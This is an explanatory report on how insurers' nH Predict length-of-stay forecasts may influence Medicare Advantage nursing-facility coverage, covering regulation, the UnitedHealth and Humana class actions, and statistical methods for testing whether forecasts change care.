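The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations came closer to addressing the problem in its October 2024 report. It recommended that CMS expand its rules for plans' utilization management committees so that predictive software doesn't have "undue influence" on the people reviewing cases. Since 2024, every plan has needed such a committee, led by a medical director, to review its policies each year.

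This is a better standard than "alone" because it would cover a forecast that sways a physician without replacing them. It is also harder to apply, because a committee would have to decide how much influence is undue, and physicians who usually agree with a good forecast may be right. The recommendation would cover staff targets only if a coordinator who approves days or refers cases counts as a reviewer. It seems sensible to count coordinators, since their choices affect which cases reach a physician.

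### Proposals dropped and a pilot that pays for savings

CMS proposed to go further in December 2024. One proposal would have required plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system helped make the decision. Another would have defined "internal coverage criteria" to include any tool outside Medicare's rules that a plan relies on to judge medical necessity. Under that definition, a patient could have argued that nH Predict was a coverage criterion and that the plan had to publish it, though UnitedHealth would presumably have replied that its physicians don't rely on the tool.

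The administration changed before CMS issued the final rule in April 2025. CMS left out both proposals, although it said it might address AI again in later rules. It confirmed that patients can appeal a decision a plan makes during treatment, but this changed little for nursing stays because those patients could already request a fast appeal.

Since January 2026, a separate rule has required plans to answer standard prior authorization requests within seven days and give a specific reason for each denial. The extra detail could help a family appeal, but it wouldn't reveal whether a forecast influenced the denial, since "no longer needs daily therapy" is a specific reason whether or not a forecast prompted the review.

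In January 2026 CMS began a pilot called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. It brings prior authorization to selected services in traditional Medicare in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review the requests with the help of AI, and CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for its performance on other measures.

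WISeR involves no length-of-stay forecast because it covers services such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis, not nursing stays. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a service. CMS pays the company, not the individual clinician, from the savings, much as insurers once shared savings with naviHealth. This rewards the company for catching waste, but also for refusing care that a patient needs if nobody successfully challenges the refusal. Federal policy therefore doesn't rule out payment from savings, provided that a clinician makes the final decision.

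### State laws that stop short of Medicare Advantage

Several states have stricter laws on software in insurance reviews. Under a California law in force since 2025, an insurer's software may not base a decision solely on data about a group of patients. The software must consider the individual patient's records, and the insurer must keep it open to inspection. Texas went further in 2025 and barred reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. Using a forecast as just one factor in a denial might violate the Texas law.

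Neither law controls what a Medicare Advantage plan covers. Congress provided that federal standards for these plans override state law, "other than State licensing laws or State laws relating to plan solvency". A state can license an insurer and check that it has enough money to pay claims, but it can't tell the insurer how to review a Medicare Advantage member's nursing stay. In Texas, for example, the state's protection against automated denials applies to a 60-year-old with state-regulated insurance but not to a 70-year-old in Medicare Advantage.

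Uniform rules save national insurers such as UnitedHealthcare and Humana the cost of following fifty different review procedures, and plans could spend that money on benefits. But when federal standards replace state ones, patients depend on CMS to regulate what the states no longer can, and CMS has so far not regulated review dates or staff targets.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

A member who thinks a plan has broken the federal rules can appeal a denial or complain to CMS. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs relied mainly on state law to challenge UnitedHealth's general way of making decisions. They filed a class action on November 14, 2023, with seven claims, including breach of contract, fraud and violations of state insurance statutes.

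In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. According to AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a law firm's account of the ruling, the plaintiffs argued that two of the five should survive because the court would only need to read the insurance agreement to decide them, but the judge disagreed. He also declined to extend an earlier decision that had left states some control over pharmacy benefits, because Medicare's standards for coverage decisions leave states less room to regulate.

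The two remaining claims allege that UnitedHealth breached its contracts with members and its implied duty of good faith, the duty not to deprive the other side of what a contract was meant to give them. Both depend on the Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a member's benefits. According to the ruling, UnitedHealthcare stated there that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, but the plaintiffs allege that it used AI instead. Judge Tunheim let these claims proceed because they rest on the company's promise, not on Medicare law. He later confirmed that the plaintiffs can sue only over breaches of that document's terms.

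So the court will mainly have to decide who made the decisions, not whether they were right. The company would have kept its promise even if a physician wrongly denied coverage to someone who still needed therapy, and would have broken it if software denied the claim of a patient who was ready to leave. The wording may also help UnitedHealth. Coordinators are arguably "clinical services staff", so one who followed a target would still be a clinician making a decision.

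In August 2025, UnitedHealth tried to narrow the case further by asking the court to consider first whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, so that it could seek judgment before producing evidence about anyone else. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025). If she had agreed, the case could have ended on the facts of a few patients.

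### What the March 2026 order opens and closes

The parties then disputed which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated March 9, Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must provide | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and who developed it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
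| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and projected savings on those claims | The wider value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Discipline records of other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
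| Coverage decisions | Nursing facility policies since 2017, and the names of staff who decided to issue notices to 300 members | Policies at rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, and staff names for the rest of the proposed class |

The staff records may be the most useful because they could show whether managers disciplined coordinators for missing the length-of-stay target, and whether the target stayed in use after 2023. UnitedHealth had offered records only on medical directors, but the judge found the coordinators' records directly relevant.

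The projected savings from shorter stays would fit both the plaintiffs' account and UnitedHealth's, since a company that expected to cut wasteful days would project savings too. UnitedHealth argued that ordinary profit-seeking isn't evidence of bad faith, and that seems right. A document that attributed the savings to holding patients to their forecast lengths of stay would be much more damaging.

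The AI Review Board's papers could show what the company knew. If the board checked whether coverage tended to end on the forecast date, its results would be better evidence than anything now public. If it never checked, that would be a weakness in its oversight but wouldn't show that the forecast had changed any stays.

With the names of staff who decided on notices for 300 members, the plaintiffs' lawyers can question them about how they used the forecast. Testimony from many physicians that they had approved denials without reading the records would support the contract claims, because it would suggest that UnitedHealth had not kept its promise of decisions by physicians. UnitedHealth would have a strong defense if the physicians described careful reviews, even if targets had affected which cases reached them.

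Without the data, the plaintiffs probably won't be able to tell whether the forecasts are too short for some groups. Leaving the data out is defensible in a contract case, because software could replace physicians whether or not its forecasts are accurate. But the lawsuit could then resolve the contract question without establishing how good the forecasts are.

The judge excluded documents for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals as irrelevant because the plaintiffs offered no evidence that naviHealth uses nH Predict there. This is a greater loss for anyone trying to work out what the tool did, because the records could have helped explain why denials rose at these hospitals as well as at nursing facilities.

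UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to comply. It asked for more time, citing the volume of data and records "going back nearly nine years", as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The court extended the deadline again in May (*Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026). The plaintiffs did not oppose either extension.

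### The dispute over damages

In August 2026 the two sides disputed whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which bars ordinary lawsuits that challenge a price a regulator has approved. For example, if a state approves an electricity price, a customer usually can't win damages by arguing that it should have been lower. Medicare Advantage plans submit bids to CMS each year, and UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that the doctrine protects the rates CMS approves.

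The defense responds to how the plaintiffs want to measure their losses. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members paid for a plan with the promised review process and got one that was worth less. The plaintiffs call the difference a "price premium". For example, if a member paid $40 a month for a plan that would have been worth $35 without the promised review, the loss would be $5 a month, even if the member never needed a nursing facility. As an alternative, the plaintiffs propose compensation for the breaches themselves.

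Overpayment is an attractive theory for a class action because everyone who bought the plan would have the same kind of loss, and nobody would have to prove that a particular denial was wrong. But it is hard to apply to Medicare Advantage because, as UnitedHealth Group points out, many members pay no premium, so it isn't obvious what they overpaid.

UnitedHealth said it learned only on April 30, 2026 that the plaintiffs might argue its bids had misled CMS into approving rates that were too high. The plaintiffs replied that they had disclosed the overpayment theory in their 2023 complaint, and that UnitedHealth had identified the defense by mid-May but waited until August to ask the court's permission to add it. Judge Elkins sided with UnitedHealth on September 1 after a 41-minute hearing, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She issued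 no written order. UnitedHealth Group added the defense to its answer three days later.

She allowed UnitedHealth to raise the defense but did not rule that it succeeds. The plaintiffs cite a 2023 decision in a case against another insurer, Illinois Farmers, in which the doctrine didn't block claims about a practice the insurer had not disclosed to the regulator. Judge Tunheim also presided over that case. If he takes the same approach here, the success of the defense may depend largely on what UnitedHealth told CMS about how it reviews nursing stays.

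The bids could be relevant to more than damages. The plaintiffs have asked for every bid since 2017, along with the data behind the bids' estimates of post-acute care. Those estimates could show how many nursing days the company expected to pay for before and after it began using nH Predict. If the number fell, that wouldn't prove the tool was the cause, since stays were getting shorter across Medicare.

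The case is three years old but still at an early stage. When UnitedHealth filed its motion on August 10, neither side had deposed any fact witnesses. Judge Elkins moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert reports to October 14. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set a December 31 deadline for the plaintiffs to request class certification and required the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. The court issued another scheduling order on September 18, so those dates may have changed. As of mid-October, Georgetown Law's list of major filings showed no ruling on class certification or on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

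The importance of the case may well depend on class certification. UnitedHealth argues that the claims involve "highly individualized facts and circumstances" because each patient had a different condition and review. The plaintiffs need to show a common practice, such as physicians routinely deferring to the tool. If they can't, the case will cover only a handful of patients.

### Barrows v. Humana

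In December 2023, patients with Humana plans filed a suit in Kentucky that names only Humana as a defendant. Humana is a customer of naviHealth and doesn't own it. Many of the allegations match those against UnitedHealth, including discipline for employees who depart from the forecast and the disputed reversal rate of over 90 percent, so the Humana suit isn't independent evidence for those claims.

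The plaintiffs also allege that Humana refuses to give patients their nH Predict reports and issues new denials after patients win appeals. They say Humana agrees to pay when a case reaches a federal administrative judge, so that no one ever gets to the highest level of appeal.

That last allegation matters because Medicare law normally requires patients to complete every stage of appeal before suing over benefits, and these plaintiffs hadn't. Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings found in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) that the requirement didn't apply to their contract and good-faith claims, which concern the review process members paid for, not the benefits Humana denied. The plaintiffs brought these claims on behalf of everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including people who never claimed benefits.

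In the background section of the opinion, the judge writes that Humana uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. At that stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the statement is not a finding.

The plaintiffs had brought eight claims and conceded at a hearing in April 2025 that federal law overrode three of them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Jennings let four proceed that August: breach of contract, breach of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. Judge Tunheim had dismissed the unjust enrichment claim against UnitedHealth, so the two courts, neither of which has to follow the other, disagree about which claims Medicare law overrides.

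The Kentucky case is broader than the Minnesota case because it includes a fraud claim. The Minnesota plaintiffs have to show that UnitedHealth broke a written promise. The Kentucky plaintiffs can also try to show that Humana misled people into believing it would assess their claims individually, so what Humana knew about the tool matters more. This may be harder for them to investigate, because naviHealth built the tool and belongs to a different company, and the records of how it trained and evaluated its coordinators are probably not in Humana's files.

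*Order* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, gave the plaintiffs suing Humana until October 15, 2026 to ask for class certification. As part of the agreement that produced this schedule, the plaintiffs accepted Humana's addition of a defense not named in the order. Humana has until January 13, 2027 to respond on certification, and the plaintiffs have until April 13 to reply, so a decision on the class is unlikely before the spring of 2027.

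## Testing whether a forecast is changing care

No public study tests whether nH Predict's forecasts affect when coverage ends. A good test would compare patients' stays with the stays they would have had if staff had never seen the forecast. Researchers could do this in several ways, but each needs records that insurers don't normally publish.

### Why accuracy can't settle it

Comparing forecasts with actual stays can't show whether a forecast is changing care, because enforcing a forecast makes it look accurate. A model can also look inaccurate because doctors acted on its alerts and prevented the event it predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect for a hospital model in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. The model's true predictive ability stayed the same, but when the share of patients getting preventive treatment rose by 16 percentage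 points, its measured sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, was off by about 40 percent.

Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much treatment the model added and how well the treatment works. Suppose a model leads to follow-up visits for 30 more patients in every 100, and each visit lowers the chance of readmission by 10 percentage points. The added visits prevent about 3 readmissions per 100 patients, and an analyst can add these to the observed count before judging the model's predictions. The method handles only yes-or-no outcomes, so it might help check nH Predict's forecast of readmission but not its forecast of days.

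A rise in accuracy can be a sign of either harm or benefit. In the cancer example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a higher AUC was a sign of harm because the hospital had previously treated everyone. If it had previously treated no one and had used the model to start treating patients with a good prognosis, a higher AUC would have meant that the model helped.

An enforced forecast of length of stay can do harm even when it is correct. If staff end coverage on day 17 because the forecast was 17 days, the forecast is correct, but a patient who needed 24 days loses a week of coverage. The assumption that only wrong predictions do harm would therefore fail here. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses that assumption to limit how large a model's effect could be, and notes that it may fail if physicians act contrary to the predictions.

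### Hiding the forecast at random

The most convincing test would be to run the tool for every patient but show staff the forecasts for only a random subset. The software would save every forecast, so researchers could compare patients whose reviewers saw a forecast with patients who had the same forecast but whose reviewers didn't see it. They would need the date of each review, notice and last covered day, and a record of which staff saw each forecast.

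Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many people a similar experiment needs. They assign yes-or-no predictions at random and compare the outcomes. If *a* and *b* are the shares of patients in the two groups whose coverage has ended by a given day, the number needed in each group is roughly

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

The 3.84 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. If coverage ended by the forecast day for 60 percent of patients when staff saw the forecast and 50 percent when they didn't, each group would need about 190 patients. With 52 and 50 percent, each would need about 4,800. These are minimums, since trials of these sizes would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting the effect requires about twice as many patients.

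Some effects are too small to detect with a sample of any practical size. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their method on data from a clothing website that had placed recommended items at random. For male shoppers, position had a tiny effect on clicks, and the method detected it only about half the time with samples of 100,000. naviHealth probably wouldn't have this problem. If its 1,500 or so continued-stay coordinators each had 27 patients, as one did in STAT's reporting, about 40,000 patients would be available at any one time.

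Because enforcement can leave the average stay unchanged, researchers should also compare how far stays end from the forecast in each group.

Another difficulty is that a coordinator who has seen hundreds of forecasts for broken hips can guess the next one. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning whole teams or facilities to work with or without the tool, as *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends for hospital models. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed. They also need more patients, because patients with the same coordinator tend to have similar stays.

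Hiding the forecast from coordinators would achieve little if managers still scored them against it. A trial could have three groups of coordinators: one that sees the forecast and has a target, one that sees the forecast but has no target, and one that has neither. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the target alone.

Ansari and colleagues object on ethical grounds to withholding a model's output once it has become part of standard care, since patients may lose something useful. That objection is weaker here because the trial could hide the forecast only from coverage reviewers and still give it to the people ordering walkers and arranging home care.

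The patients whose forecasts are hidden would also allow a fair measure of the forecast's accuracy. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) makes this point about the control groups of randomized trials, where the intervention hasn't altered the outcomes.

### Do coverage endings cluster on the forecast day?

An easier test uses existing records to check whether coverage ends on the forecast day more often than expected. *Strategic Patient Discharge* (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2017) used a similar test for the day of a patient's stay when Medicare's payment to long-term care hospitals jumped. The hospitals discharged 6.8 percent of patients in the three days before the jump and 25.7 percent in the three days after.

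Eliason and colleagues had good evidence that recovery alone didn't explain the spike in discharges at the payment thresholds. Medicare had based each threshold on the average stay for the diagnosis, so patients might have been getting better at about that time. UnitedHealth could offer the same explanation for discharges near a forecast date. But the thresholds differed between diagnoses and from year to year, and the spike moved with them. In 2002, before the payment rule took effect, there was no visible spike on the days that later became thresholds. Deaths, which hospitals can't schedule, were unrelated to the payments.

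To apply the test to nH Predict, researchers would first need to choose one forecast per patient, since staff reportedly ran the tool more than once. The earliest forecast that the coordinator used is best, because a later one may reflect plans already under way. Researchers would also need a rule for fractions of a day, such as counting 16.6 days as day 17.

They would then subtract the forecast day from the last covered day. Frances Walter's result would be zero, because her coverage ended on day 17. Finally, they would count how many stays ended at each distance from the forecast and compare the pattern with that of similar patients whose reviewers had no forecast. The table shows invented results for 1,000 patients in each group.

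| When coverage ended | Reviewers had the forecast | Reviewers had no forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 days before the forecast day | 350 | 380 |
| 1 to 3 days before | 100 | 110 |
| On the forecast day or in the next 2 days | 270 | 120 |
| 3 or more days after | 280 | 390 |

Among patients whose reviewers had the forecast, 27 percent of stays ended in the three days starting on the forecast day, compared with 10 percent in the three days before. This jump could mean that the forecast changed care, but a very accurate forecast would also produce a peak, because stays would end close to the forecast day. The second group, whose reviewers did not have the forecast, shows that only 12 percent would have ended in those three days anyway. The other 15 points, or 150 patients, are the apparent effect of using the forecast.

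If the second group's figure had also been 27 percent, the peak would be evidence that the forecast was accurate, not that it had influenced anyone.

The effect is clearer among patients who were still covered when the forecast day arrived. Coverage ended within three days for 49 percent of them (270 of 550) when reviewers had the forecast and for 24 percent (120 of 510) when they didn't. That is 150 more patients with the forecast. If the forecast only moved endings into that window, it shortened the stays of 110 of these patients and lengthened the stays of the other 40.

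Finding a suitable comparison group is the hard part. Patients whose forecasts were hidden would be ideal. Otherwise, someone with access to the model could run it on patient records from before the insurer adopted it or from another insurer. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) describes this kind of borrowing from another period or population, and calls the borrowed group a "placebo group". *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) cautions that researchers must separately justify assuming that the two groups would have had the same share of cases at the threshold, because a close match on other days isn't enough to show it.

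Traditional Medicare would be a poor choice because its copayment makes day 20 the most common day to leave, with 3.7 percent of discharges in the study by Werner and colleagues. Forecasts of about 20 days would look misleadingly accurate. Weekly routines can also create peaks, so *Length of hospital stays and financial incentives*, a study of Dutch rehabilitation centers, adjusted for the day of the week and patients' characteristics. Discharges still jumped at a payment threshold on day 15 for several types of patient.

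Clustering would show influence but not necessarily harm. Some of the 110 patients may have gone home sooner because their equipment was ready. Researchers would have to read the therapists' notes to find out how many still needed skilled care.

The forecast could be changing care even without clustering, because a coordinator could meet naviHealth's reported target for combined days by ending any stay early, on any day. A better check for that kind of target is whether coordinators who are over it end their next patients' stays sooner than those who are under it.

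### Learning from forecasts already on file

Without a comparison group, researchers would have to compare similar patients who received different forecasts. This is difficult when a model always gives the same forecast for the same description, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions under which researchers can still determine the forecasts' effect from past records.

One way to test whether a forecast is changing care is to use forecasts that contain some randomness. If the software added a random day or two to each forecast, similar patients would get different numbers and researchers could compare their stays. In simulations based on census data, a small amount of noise was enough. But researchers could learn only about forecasts that such patients had some chance of getting. They would learn little from adding or subtracting a day about what a forecast of 40 days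 would have done for Walter.

Researchers can also detect a forecast's effect on care when the model is more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose recovery time rises in a straight line with a patient's disability score, but the model's forecasts follow a curve. If actual lengths of stay curve in the same way, the forecasts must be the cause. This inference holds only if recovery time does rise in a straight line and the forecast's effect simply adds to it.

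The test also requires forecasts to be used in steps, as when staff round them to whole days. Patients with forecasts of 16.4 and 16.6 days are almost identical, but staff would plan for day 16 in one case and day 17 in the other. A jump in length of stay between the two groups would suggest that the planned date caused it. The comparison is most reliable for patients whose forecasts are close to the rounding point.

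All of these methods need a record of the forecast each patient received, which organizations often don't store alongside the patient's outcome. They also assume that one patient's forecast doesn't affect another patient's stay. A target for combined days would break that assumption, because one long stay puts pressure on the coordinator to shorten others. In the simulations where none of the conditions held, using past forecasts to predict the effect of a new model gave worse results than ignoring them.

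### Before and after adoption

Researchers could instead compare the change in average stay at plans that adopt the tool with the change over the same period at plans that don't. Suppose average stays fall from 25 days to 20 at the adopting plans and from 26 to 23 at the others. Since stays fell by 3 days without the tool, its estimated effect is a reduction of 2 days rather than 5.

Even the 2-day difference may not be an effect of the forecast. If stays at the adopting plans had already been falling by a day a year more than stays elsewhere, and the two measurements are two years apart, the earlier trend explains the whole difference. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) shows how misleading it can be to ignore such a trend, with an example in which average outcomes are better after an organization introduces an AI system, but worse than they would have been if the earlier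 improvement had continued.

This design therefore needs several years of data from before adoption and details about each plan's patients. UnitedHealthcare would be a difficult case because it began using naviHealth only months before the pandemic. Because naviHealth supplied reviewers as well as software, the comparison would measure their combined effect.

The reported tightening of the staff target from 3 percent to 1 percent in 2023 could be more useful. If the model stayed the same, any sudden change in stays would suggest that the target caused it, rather than the forecast. But naviHealth may also have changed how it counted short stays that year.

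An insurer could make such a tool much easier to evaluate by introducing it in different regions on different dates. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) lists staggered introduction among the alternatives when a randomized trial isn't possible.

### Judging stays by what happens to patients

These date comparisons don't show whether shorter stays hurt patients. To find that out, researchers need to track patients' function, readmissions and deaths, and compare the results with those of patients whose reviewers didn't use the forecast.

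The measure of improvement can change the result. Roy and colleagues found slightly more functional improvement among Medicare Advantage members. But *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes* (Achola, Stevenson and Keohane, 2023) covered 2,357 people who had used post-acute care and found that fewer plan members reported improvement themselves. The studies differ in other ways too, but patients may know about difficulties at home that don't appear in official records.

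A patient who leaves on day 17 has had less time to recover than one who leaves on day 30, so measuring patients' function on the day they leave would bias the comparison against shorter stays. Measuring everyone 60 or 90 days after hospital discharge would be fairer, but it requires finding people after they go home. *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare*, the study of Ohio's retired state employees, called for longer follow-up of patients' function.

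The measured readmission rate also depends on when the 30 days start. The copayment study found that each lost day raised the rate by 1.5 points when counting from hospital discharge, but by 0.9 points when counting from discharge from the nursing facility. For each lost day, Medicare also spent $179 more per patient in the 90 days after the facility stay. An insurer that counted only the nursing days it saved would miss that added spending.

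Whatever the measure, researchers should decide before they see the results to report it separately for patients with the longest forecasts.

### Using a forecast without enforcing it

An insurer could start to make forecasts harder to use as targets, while keeping their benefits, by forecasting function instead of days of care. A family could use a forecast such as "70 percent of similar patients can climb three stairs by week three" to prepare, and it doesn't contain a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group says nH Predict already forecasts function, so the change might require little work there, but other developers would need regular, consistent assessments of patients. Staff could still misuse the forecast. A reviewer might decide that a patient who has fallen behind it won't improve and no longer needs therapy, even though Medicare coverage doesn't depend on recovering on schedule.

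A forecast could also state the policy it assumes. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could forecast the risk of default at each interest rate, so that its own pricing no longer distorts the prediction. A nursing forecast could similarly read "24 days if the facility's therapists decide when she leaves, 17 days under this plan's usual reviews." The gap would show the family how much the plan's reviews shorten stays. To produce both numbers, developers need data on similar patients under both policies, ideally from a trial. Without a trial, they have to assume that their records capture every important difference between the two groups. An insurer might also be reluctant to publish the gap.

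Showing a range is simpler. For the woman with the broken hip, the forecast of 17 days came from ten patients, eight of whom stayed between 10 and 25 days. "Usually 10 to 25 days" is harder to mistake for a deadline, although less helpful for scheduling a home aide. Some models can also return "I don't know" when a patient is too unlike those in the training data, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out. But staff can enforce the top of a range as they can a single number. Jim's forecast was already a range, and his coverage ended just after the top of it.

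Insurers could also leave adherence to the forecast out of staff evaluations. This seems the most direct remedy for objective drift, and it requires no new model. High agreement between staff and a model is a poor measure of good work anyway, because it may reflect sensible reliance or too much deference. Managers would lose an easy way to spot coordinators who approve unnecessary days. They could have clinicians audit a random sample of decisions, including approvals, but that takes time. Even after the change, managers could keep up the pressure informally or set a target for average length of stay instead.

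Finally, developers could exclude managed stays when they retrain the model, so that it doesn't learn from its own effects. But excluding only the stays that were cut short can make the forecast even shorter. In the earlier example of seven patients, retraining under a cap lowered the forecast from 16.6 days to 13.5. Dropping the three stays that the cap cut short would lower it to 11.3 days, because only the patients who recovered fastest would remain.

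Developers would have to leave every stay that the insurer managed out of the training data, whether or not it ended early. That would leave them with older records or with traditional Medicare patients, whose facilities have a reason to keep them longer, so the forecast might be too long. Patients whose forecasts were hidden would be a better source, but the insurer would have to keep hiding forecasts for as long as it retrained the model.

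### Does cost control need a standard?

An insurer could object that these remedies leave it no way to control spending. Somebody has to decide when a stay is too long, and a forecast based on thousands of similar patients may be fairer than each reviewer's instinct. Without the forecast, reviewers' decisions might vary more, and facilities paid by the day would have little reason to discharge patients.

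This is a good argument for having a standard, but a weaker one for making that standard a number of days. Medicare's coverage test already sets a standard for the individual patient. To monitor overall spending, an insurer can compare the total days used across the company with the total forecast and investigate large gaps, without giving each coordinator a target.

Payers can also limit costs without setting a target for each patient. Under Medicare's bundled payments, hospitals take responsibility for the cost of a whole episode of care. *The Association between Bundled Payment Participation and Changes in Medical Episode Outcomes* found that average nursing stays fell from 8.9 to 8.4 days for patients of participating hospitals and rose from 7.6 to 7.8 days for patients of other hospitals. The reduction was 0.4 days greater for frail patients than for others, with no relative increase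 in readmissions within 90 days.

Bundled payments still reward hospitals for short stays, and the study's readmission figures can't show whether frail patients could look after themselves when they left. An insurer that dropped its day targets would still need to check how those patients were managing at home.
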